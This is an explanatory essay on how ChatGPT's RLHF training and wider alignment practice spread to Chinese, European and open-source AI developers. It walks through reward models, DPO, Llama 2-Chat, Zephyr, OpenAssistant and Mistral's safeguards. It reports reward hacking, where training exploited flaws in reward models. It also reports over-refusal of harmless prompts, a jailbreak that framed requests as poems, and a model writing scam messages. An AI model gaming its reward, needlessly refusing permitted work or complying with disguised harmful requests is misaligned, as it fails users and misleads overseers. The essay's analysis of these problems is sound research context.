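# How ChatGPT changed alignment work at AI developers in China, Europe and the open-source world

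## ChatGPT, its training method and the developers outside the frontier

ChatGPT is a chat assistant from the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview, listed its known faults and asked users to report more. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quoted Sam Altman, the company's co-founder, calling it an "early demo of what's possible".

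ChatGPT had a million sign-ups after five days, 100 million weekly users within a year and 800 million by October 2025, according to 문's report for the Korean outlet iNews24, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion, the Russian agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that came out of alignment research. That research tries to make models do what their developers and users intend without causing harm. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and developers train the assistant to score well with that second model. The method spread once every company that made language models wanted a chat assistant. It is much less clear whether the rest of the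 leading labs' alignment work spread too. That work includes refusals, safety testing, published documentation and rules about when to hold a model back, and a company can sell a good chatbot with very little of it.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which can only continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. In one example, the researchers asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, also in French, which would be a sensible continuation of a web page of writing exercises but are useless as an answer.

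OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by about 40 contractors. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples, which in this case covered some 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

The contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts at this stage could yield many times that number of comparisons. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had tried asking for scores instead, but people struggled to score consistently, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

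The comparisons train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The idea is older than chatbots: in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people chose between short video clips of a system's behaviour, and a model learned a reward from their choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives it in this form:

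$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, which gives a probability of about 73% that a person would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives about 95%.

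Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. In the worked case, the error is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. The data are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. "Human feedback" here means the rough average preference of a few dozen contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions.

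In the last stage the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization nudges the assistant towards whatever scored well. The goal has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0})$$

The first part is the expected reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The second is a penalty equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant in training, π, has moved from the model it started as, π₀. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. With β at 0.1, an answer that is now 100 times as likely as at the start loses about 0.46 points, so the change raises the total only if the reward model scores the new answer higher by more than that.

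The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and training will exploit its mistakes. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for cheerful text without the penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Subtler failures take longer to appear. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a summarizing model to score higher and higher on its reward model. Human judges liked the summaries more at first, then less, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

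There is some doubt about how much the penalty itself contributes. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it acted much like stopping training early and gave no better result for the same distance moved from the original model. Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, set the penalty's weight, β, at only 0.001 in its early work and suspected it could do without the penalty.

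Two results from Ouyang and colleagues probably mattered more than the mathematics to a company thinking about copying this method. Their contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The main training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. With that much extra computing and some paid contractors, a developer got a product that people liked far more.

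The method used to train ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was public before the chatbot launched in November 2022. OpenAI had published it in March and Anthropic followed with its own version in April, while Google's sister company DeepMind had already trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with human feedback. The launch increased demand for the method. Some developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, so it is risky to credit ChatGPT with every later use of it.

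The phrase "trained with human feedback" also covers several different methods. On launch day, VentureBeat published an explanation by the data company Scale AI of how two of OpenAI's commercial models differed. The older model had learned only from demonstrations and highly rated samples, while the newer one had been trained with full RLHF. Developers later found other shortcuts, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

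### One procedure, two ends

The assistant becomes more useful if the contractors pick the more useful answer, and safer if they pick the less harmful one. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the two criteria can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which annotators ranked two answers to the question of how to become a serial killer, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The fuller, better organized answer ranked higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

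When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put the user's wishes first, because doing otherwise required design decisions that they preferred to leave for later. They reported that in most cases the model did what the user asked, even where that could lead to harm. They added that the same technique could teach a model to refuse, and that they planned to try it.

Anthropic has tried helpful-only RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For one, people asked the model for help and marked the better answer. For the other, they tried to provoke it into harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming, and marked the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one set did worse than chance on the other. An assistant trained only for helpfulness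 was far easier to provoke than one trained on both sets. Later that year, for *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic deliberately trained purely helpful assistants as the starting point for a further experiment. Helpful-only RLHF is therefore workable, and two of the leading labs have built such models.

Developers with modest means have had a technical reason to leave harmlessness out of their training, on top of any commercial one. In Anthropic's tests, RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the scores of small models on standard benchmarks and raised those of larger ones. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. Those trained for both kept only about 60% of what the specialised models got right.

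The losses were also uneven. On a test of refusing offensive requests, the mixed models kept 87% of the specialists' correct judgements, while on several tests with deliberately misleading answers they kept about a quarter. This fits Bai and colleagues' observation four years earlier that a model quickly learns to score well on hostile prompts, because it needs little more than a sentence like "I can't answer that". Learning to explain what is wrong with a request, or to tell a dangerous question from an awkward one, is much harder. Some of their early assistants, for example, recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

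A bare refusal is the most visible part of a safe assistant and the easiest to produce. Millions of people saw ChatGPT refuse requests. In its launch post, OpenAI listed rejecting inappropriate requests among the things the chat format made possible, but admitted that the model would sometimes carry out harmful instructions.

### The frontier and the rest

"Frontier lab" here means OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose models have been the most capable for most of the time since 2022. Developers outside the frontier fall into three groups: Chinese companies, such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek; European companies, of which the French firm Mistral AI is the best known; and the open-source world. The open-source world is a loose collection of companies, academic groups and hobbyists who publish models with downloadable parameters (open-weight models) or modify models that others have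 published.

The line between frontier developers and others reflects their ability, not their conduct, and it isn't sharp. In *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, Matsakis (2023) put Chinese developers one to two years behind the Americans for most of the preceding decade, but also reported a Microsoft executive's view that the gap was a matter of months.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is hard to classify. It has the money, computing power and research staff of a frontier lab, but its language models have mostly trailed those of the leading three. Unlike them, it let outsiders download its models, the Llama series, including, from Llama 2 in 2023, versions already trained for chat. Much open-source work started from those models, so Meta belongs with the developers outside the frontier as their supplier. It is very unrepresentative of them, however, and the work of its safety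 staff is weak evidence about what small groups fine-tuning Llama in their spare time did.

### Telling practice from surface

A refusal on the screen can come from years of careful work or from an afternoon's fine-tuning. Three tests help to tell them apart.

A developer meets the *Work* criterion if it did any alignment work at all. Anthropic's 2022 project clearly meets it on harmlessness, since its first batch of data alone held 42,000 comparisons from people trying to make the model misbehave. InstructGPT does not, because its developers had postponed work on harmlessness.

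The test of *effect* is whether the work reliably changes what the model does. Anthropic's assistant passes again, at least by the standard of the time, because people who attacked it got much less harmful material out of it than out of the helpful-only version. InstructGPT fails on toxic language. With an instruction to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. That figure is accurate but rather misleading on its own, because the advantage vanished without the instruction, and InstructGPT was much worse than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic.

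*Authority* is whether a safety finding can stop or change a release. Ziegler and colleagues describe an overnight training run in which a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write text that would get the lowest ratings. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and the labelers had no way to halt the run, so it continued to the end. Ziegler and colleagues wished for something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker on the assembly line stop production. A developer passes the authority test if someone has similar power to stop a release, even when the product is late and a competitor has just launched. Authority is the hardest of the three to judge because outsiders can rarely see whether anyone has that power.

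There are several accounts of what happened after ChatGPT, and they lead one to expect different things from these tests.

The hopeful account is that alignment practice spread to developers outside the frontier. Bai and colleagues had argued that alignment training makes large models easier to use with almost no loss of ability, so hardly any developer has a reason to skip it. If they were right, companies competing with ChatGPT adopted RLHF because it helped sell their products, and harmlessness data, red-teaming and specialist staff came with it. Developers outside the frontier should then have all three, and their models should still refuse harmful requests when users reword them.

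A more sceptical account of the same commercial pressure is that customers pay for helpfulness, and a simple refusal is enough to avoid an embarrassing screenshot. On this view, developers copied ChatGPT's outward behaviour, including its apologetic tone, with little alignment work behind it. Their models would refuse obviously harmful requests but give in under slight pressure, and their documentation would be thin.

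Others attribute the change to the state. Matsakis pointed out that Chinese companies had to censor politically sensitive material whatever OpenAI did, and that Baidu's image generator refused to draw Tiananmen Square before Baidu had released a rival to ChatGPT. If rules drove the change, its timing should follow the laws, and the refusals should cover the topics that worry officials. But state and market were already hard to separate, because the authorities were promoting chatbots as well as regulating them. In February 2023, when every large Chinese technology company was working on a chatbot, Beijing's city government published a white paper that promised support for models "comparable to ChatGPT" (Zhang, 2023, *China's ChatGPT Fever*).

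Some developers, mostly in the open-source world, considered the refusal norm and rejected it on principle. They argue that whether an answer does harm depends on who wants it and why. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that toxic text is useful to somebody building a filter for it, and that their model reflected the preferences of their contractors, their customers and OpenAI's own researchers. One can accept all of this and conclude that the person who runs the model should decide what it will answer, rather than a company in San Francisco. This group is particularly hard to measure, because a model that never refuses looks the same from outside whether its developer removed refusals after careful thought or never added any.

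## What open-source and European developers said they did

Open alignment work began before ChatGPT. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later, and hoped that other researchers would routinely publish such data. They also warned that the harmlessness conversations, in which contractors always chose the worse answer, were suited to finding bad behaviour but probably not to teaching good behaviour.

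Anthropic released its harmlessness data, and other developers used it. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, counted 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and 122,387 of its helpfulness comparisons among the public data available for training Meta's chat model. This was a very direct transfer from a frontier lab, because Meta's reward model learned from judgements made by Anthropic's contractors. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls Anthropic's collection "a standard benchmark for alignment research".

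CarperAI, a lab within the research collective EleutherAI, was also working on an open copy of InstructGPT. It opened a code repository for the project on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's launch, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Around the same time, CarperAI published trlX, the first public code for applying RLHF to models with billions of parameters. It also announced a coalition with Scale AI, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and others to train an instruction-following model and give it away. Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, put the model's planned size at 70 billion parameters.

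CarperAI gave both safety and usefulness as reasons for its work on RLHF, which it called "an essential step" towards models fit for public use. It seems to have achieved less than it planned. The European Open Source AI Index, for which Liesenfeld (2025) writes, lists one CarperAI model, StableVicuna, which builds on a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. CarperAI's project was already under way when ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not prompt it.

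BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that made the BLOOM family of multilingual open-weight models, tried to limit misuse through its licence. The licence let anyone copy, modify and fine-tune the models but banned a list of uses. The bans also applied to any model derived from BLOOM, and anyone who passed a model on had to hold their own users to them. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, written by the licence's co-developers, describes this as a real difference from ordinary software licences.

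BigScience also reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do so once the model was on someone else's computer. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite presented the licence as an attempt to combine openness with responsibility and asked for comments. One user replied with a "serious concern" about a clause on generated content in places such as posts, tweets and chatbots. Drafting such a licence counts as work on release rules, but the licence can only influence people who read and obey it, and it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

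### Copies for a few hundred dollars

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of base models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. The weights soon leaked. Developers without the money to train a base model then had a good one to work on, although Meta's terms still ruled out commercial use.

Wolfe's *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution* describes how developers trained open models on the output of OpenAI's models. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for about $600 including the data. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which others could repeat for $300. GPT4All's developers used more than 800,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and compressed the resulting model so that it ran on an ordinary laptop.

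This is distillation in its simplest form. The developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to predict them, with no contractors, comparisons or reward model. The weaker model learns about refusing only from the refusals that happen to be in the data. Developers who copied ChatGPT this way got some of the outward results of OpenAI's alignment work. Controlled experiments found that the copies picked up ChatGPT's style far more readily than its knowledge.

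Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) argued in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a few labs had a monopoly on good human feedback, and set out to end it. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks on a website. They wrote prompts, replied as user or assistant, labelled one another's messages and ranked competing replies. This produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Each message could have several replies, so the conversations formed trees, and the rankings of competing replies supplied the comparisons that RLHF needs.

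OpenAssistant's refusal policy drew on the idea of informed consent. Its guidelines told volunteers playing the assistant to warn people about dangerous activities and explain the weaknesses of automated assistants, rather than refuse large categories of request. Volunteers were still told to refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. Moderators deleted messages that broke the rules, with help from a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the complaints against them. An automatic detector gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of about 2%, compared with 0.6% for those that stayed.

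RLHF raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's rating in a chatbot ranking from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the disappointing results came from the comparisons used to train the reward model. OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers written by the model being trained, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by other volunteers, so OpenAssistant's reward model was trained on few of the mistakes it would later need to detect.

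Kilcher and colleagues were frank about the other weaknesses. About 89% of the annotators were male, their median age was 26, and a small number of very active users had supplied much of the data. The researchers recommended the models for academic research only and warned that the models might behave unsafely. The project modestly meets the work criterion on harmlessness, and it had almost none of the commercial interest that drove the companies.

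### Llama 2-Chat

Meta's second release, in July 2023, was on a much larger scale. Touvron and colleagues gave a reason for it that sounded commercial. They said open base models already matched some closed ones, but none could replace finished products such as ChatGPT, because their developers had tuned them heavily to human preferences. Meta wanted to publish the tuning step too.

The team first put together 27,540 example answers, having found that a few thousand careful ones worked better than millions from public collections. It then gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, over eight times as many as in Anthropic's two sets combined. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. The reward model's error for each pair took this into account:

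$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and *m* is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. If the scores differ by 1, the error is 0.31 without a margin. With a margin of 1 it rises to 0.69, the same as for a tie without a margin. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when one answer is clearly better.

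For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and picked the safer of two answers. In 35% of these pairs, both answers were unsafe. Touvron and colleagues, aware of Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and harmlessness trade off against each other, trained a separate reward model for each. They trained the safety model on all of Meta's safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, with about 10% helpfulness data mixed in.

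Using separate models for safety and helpfulness improved safety judgments less than one might expect. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time, and the helpfulness model, which had also seen some safety data, agreed 62.8% of the time. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Many of the pairs were close calls, though, and the safety model agreed with annotators 94% of the time when they had judged one answer significantly safer.

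The team also tested whether safety training made the assistant less useful. It held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose sharply while average helpfulness stayed level, which is encouraging, although Meta's own reward models did the scoring. With all the safety data in place, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Touvron and colleagues admitted that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far".

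Over 350 people red-teamed the model, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They found that an early version would refuse a direct request but comply when asked for the answer as a song or a poem. Meta used their conversations for further training. Over several rounds, successful attacks on the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. All the exercises targeted answers in English, so they provide little evidence of how the model behaves in other languages.

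Meta said in a footnote to the Llama 2 paper that it had trained a 34-billion-parameter version but delayed its release because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Here a safety process did change a release, which is some evidence that it had authority. Meta gave up little, however, since it released three other sizes as planned, including the largest and most capable.

Anyone who downloaded the models had to accept an acceptable use policy, which forbade uses that broke laws or regulations. Meta added a guide to responsible use and sample code for filtering the model's inputs and outputs. It also released the base models, which had none of the safety training. The team had deliberately avoided heavy filtering of the base models' training data, partly so that others could use them for tasks such as detecting hate speech. It told developers to add their own safeguards. On one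 test of toxic language, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat version 0.01%.

### Preference training without a reward model

Few groups could afford over a million comparisons or the reinforcement learning that followed, which was expensive and unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), released in May, had already introduced a method, DPO, that avoids reinforcement learning. DPO has the same goal as RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but uses ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons.

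The trick starts from a known result. For any reward *r*, one can write down the assistant that best meets the goal:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal assistant π* takes the starting model's probability for each answer, π₀, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because that would mean adding up every possible answer to the prompt. But the equation also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the assistant:

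$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for each and drops out. What remains is an error that a developer can calculate for each comparison, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

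The assistant should become more likely to give the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. Before training, the assistant and the starting model are identical, so the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being the preferred one, and the error is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 100 times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, their implied rewards are 0.46 and −0.23. The difference of 0.69 corresponds to a 67% probability for the preferred answer, and the error falls to 0.41.

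Each comparison is also weighted, so a pair affects training more when the model's implied rewards get its order more badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weights could make the model's writing incoherent.

DPO appealed to small teams because it doesn't require them to train a reward model or generate new answers. The developer only has to compute how likely two existing answers are under two versions of one model. Rafailov and colleagues suggested reusing public comparisons, which also removes the cost of annotation. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat conventional RLHF at summarizing and at single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

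Like RLHF, DPO trains a model toward whatever preferences the data contains, so once the method took little compute, alignment work consisted largely of choosing the data.

### What Zephyr kept and dropped

In *Zephyr*, a team at Hugging Face (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started with Mistral AI's base model Mistral 7B and used no human annotators. They first fine-tuned it on conversations written by GPT-3.5. Then they took 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a mixture of models. GPT-4 had graded the answers for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. For each prompt, they paired the highest-graded answer with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

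Training took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. The resulting model scored 7.34 out of 10 on a conversation test, against 6.86 for the largest Llama 2-Chat, which is ten times its size, and scored slightly lower than Llama on a second test. GPT-4 judged both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues noted that it is known to favour models trained on its own output. Even allowing generously for that bias, a handful of people had come close to Meta on helpfulness with a few hours of training.

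The H4 team, whose name stands for Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy, kept the first stage of OpenAI's method and the principle of learning from comparisons. They replaced the human judges with GPT-4 and reinforcement learning with DPO. They left out safety and said so, writing that the work "does not consider safety considerations of the models", such as harmful outputs or illegal advice.

Data cleaning moved the model in the same direction. An early version kept opening its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. It had picked up these mannerisms from ChatGPT through the imitation data. The developers filtered out such responses because they made the product worse, and kept about 200,000 of 1.47 million conversations, selecting for helpfulness. They copied what users liked about ChatGPT but removed some of its mannerisms,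 which counts against the view that developers simply copied its surface style.

The two projects published examples of nearly the same request. An early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote a scam email when asked, but refused after safety training. Tunstall and colleagues asked their model for a scam text message. It wrote one before DPO, and after DPO it wrote a better one, about winning an iPhone, with a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. They thought that adding red-teaming examples to the comparisons would probably help.

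They said they had not done so because safety data is harder to produce by distillation. That is a fair reason in an experiment meant to avoid human annotation, but a rather weak one for other developers to skip safety, since Anthropic's human-made harmlessness comparisons were free to download and Meta had just used them.

### Mistral's separate safeguards

Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023 without built-in moderation. The company offered an optional safety prompt, a short instruction to behave responsibly that the person running the model could place before each conversation.

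Meta had also used safety prompts, but it trained their effect into the model, whereas Mistral's prompt remained text that anyone could delete. Touvron and colleagues put instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile requests and collected the safer answers. They then fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the instruction, a technique called context distillation. Because the prompt sometimes made good answers vague, they kept the new answer only where the safety reward model preferred it.

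Mistral offered much more by 2026, but it still kept the safeguards separate. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, summarized the documentation page for Mistral Medium 3.5 as covering the model's specifications, price, licence and programming interface. Moderation is one of the functions that customers can call, alongside chat and tool use. Anyone can also download the weights under a modified permissive licence and run them at home without using Mistral's moderation service.

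Mistral released a downloadable safeguard, Shieldstral, in August 2026. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier with 3 billion parameters that judges text and images and runs on a single graphics card. It receives an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the material to judge. It converts its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a probability, using the same formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices. The deployer chooses the probability above which content is blocked. A school might block anything above 20%, and a research tool only what exceeds 90%.

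Most classifiers of this kind learn a fixed list of harms, so a customer with different rules has to retrain them. To avoid that, Mistral trained Shieldstral on pairs of similar texts, each rewritten to break one policy but not a closely related one. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) gives the example of two nearly identical passages on ransomware, one that helps the reader deploy it and one that helps the reader detect it. The same report gives Shieldstral's average score as 84.9% on text safety and 83.8% on images. Shieldstral is serious technical work on safety, but it is a separate product and protects only those who install it.

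### Should the deployer decide?

Mistral argues that the business using a model should write the rules on harmful content, because it knows its own users and the right answer "depends on the product, the audience, and the moment". A passage that is fine in a tool for security researchers may be harmful on a mental-health platform. In Mistral's view, no single list of harms is correct, so a developer who builds one into the model will get it wrong for somebody.

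Others in the open-source world share parts of this view. BigScience said it did not want to impose its community's values on users, though it banned certain uses. Kilcher and colleagues preferred a warning to a refusal in most cases because a warning leaves the decision with the person asking. At Meta, Touvron and colleagues argued that open release spreads expertise beyond a few large companies, lets outsiders find and fix flaws, and spares small businesses the cost of training a model.

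Some deployers have no interest in safeguards. Under this arrangement, a fraudster who downloads a model to write scam messages is also the person responsible for the safeguard against them. Touvron and colleagues conceded that not everyone who uses AI models means well, and tried to train their chat model to avoid subjects such as bioterrorism and cybercrime. The argument from context is also much weaker for such subjects. Although some products should discuss ransomware, it is hard to think of one that should give the public instructions for a biological weapon.

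Cost also limits what honest deployers can do. A company with three employees cannot assemble 350 red-teamers. Shieldstral partly makes up for this, but it covers only the questions its user thinks to ask.

Supporters of user control reasonably point out that anyone with the weights, including a fraudster, can fine-tune the refusals away, so building them in mainly restrains people who were unlikely to do much harm. That is true of determined users, but most people probably run a model as it comes, so the developer's defaults determine what it refuses to do for them. Mistral's division of labour looks sensible for a bank or a hospital with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but much worse for a free download with no safeguards switched on.

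Deployers also need to know what they are deploying if they are to take responsibility for it. When Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, in December 2025, Liesenfeld criticized it for not releasing the training data. Liesenfeld argued that without documented data, nobody can properly evaluate the model or test whether it complies with the rules. Liesenfeld contrasted it with Apertus, an openly documented model from the Swiss AI Initiative that also gives outsiders access to its data. This openness lets deployers check the documentation and data, though it is not a safeguard in itself.

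Some European developers had more basic problems, among them Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known contender. In February 2025, the index Liesenfeld writes for published an account of the "silent demise" of the company's Luminous model. By April 2026, the index listed a successor, Pharia, with 7 billion parameters, about one hundredth the size of Mistral's largest model.

### Developers as their own examiners

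Most of this evidence comes from developers describing and grading their own work. Meta's raters tried about 2,000 hostile prompts on Llama 2-Chat and its rivals, and found that Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules about as often as the others or less. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that these rules, which were Meta's own, were likely to favour its model. Kilcher and colleagues reported "a high degree of consistency" between their models' answers and their guidelines but gave no figure.

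Developers' reports on their own work are more reliable about effort than about results. A company is unlikely to claim falsely that it collected 1.4 million comparisons, and developers have little to gain by admitting, as Zephyr's did, that they skipped safety work. A lack of reported work is harder to interpret, since a developer may do work without reporting it.

A report also describes only one version of a model, and developers release new ones every few months. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed models that companies and institutes had built for their own countries or regions. They found no documented safety measures for a Nordic model from the research centre AI Sweden. Technical reports from Mistral, Alibaba and two Korean companies did address safety, but they could not tell whether the measures carried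 over into later versions. Someone other than the developer has to test whether a model still refuses a scam request when the user rewords it.

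## What Chinese developers said they did

Chinese laboratories were training very large models well before ChatGPT. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviews 26 released between 2020 and 2022. Inspur, a server maker, used more computing power to train Yuan 1.0 than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and Baidu used nearly as much for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. This put both companies at roughly the scale OpenAI had reached before it began work on InstructGPT.

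Twelve of the 26 papers or announcements discussed ethics or governance, more than many Western observers expected. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, had called the lack of any discussion of bias typical of papers from Chinese research organizations. The usual topics were bias, misuse and the environmental cost of training. Inspur's researchers, for example, prompted Yuan 1.0 with opinions about traditional patriarchy, and it generated the sentence "Female fertility is the basis of social status". They conceded that a user could steer even an unbiased model this way.

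Some developers also took precautions. Alibaba's M6-10T team tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from its training data, admitted that some would remain, and recommended limiting access to certain models. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use the four models then open to the public. For two of them, Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B, applicants had to describe their background and what they wanted the model for. The other two had user agreements but no such screening.

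Ding and Xiao warn against taking the papers' rhetoric at face value, and they mention no model trained on human preferences or taught to refuse. The baseline before ChatGPT was therefore some concern about harm, some filtering and some control over access, but none of the methods that made ChatGPT an assistant.

### The rush of early 2023

Baidu announced Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, in February 2023 and presented it on 16 March with recorded demonstrations. Zhipu AI, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, had published the weights of ChatGLM-6B two days earlier. Alibaba opened Tongyi Qianwen, the first of its Qwen chatbots, to invited testers in April. That month Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, started a company called Baichuan, which published its first model in June.

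The two companies that described their early alignment work most fully both followed OpenAI's training method. The reward model in *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used the error formula from InstructGPT. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ChatGLM-RLHF* that Zhipu had trained its assistant in the same stages as ChatGPT, first fine-tuning on examples and then using RLHF. The two companies' safety work differed much more.

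### Baichuan 2

Baichuan was about five months old when it released Baichuan 2 in September 2023, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The report's safety section begins with the base model's training data, from which the team filtered out violence, pornography, hate speech and similar material. The team also collected several million Chinese and English web pages from hundreds of reputable sites, on subjects such as law, policy, vulnerable groups and "traditional virtues", and trained the model on them more often than on other pages.

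Two months earlier, Meta had deliberately avoided heavy filtering of its base models. The added training material on law and virtue has no obvious link to OpenAI either. China's rules on generative AI had taken effect a few weeks before the release, so official expectations probably explain this step better than ChatGPT does.

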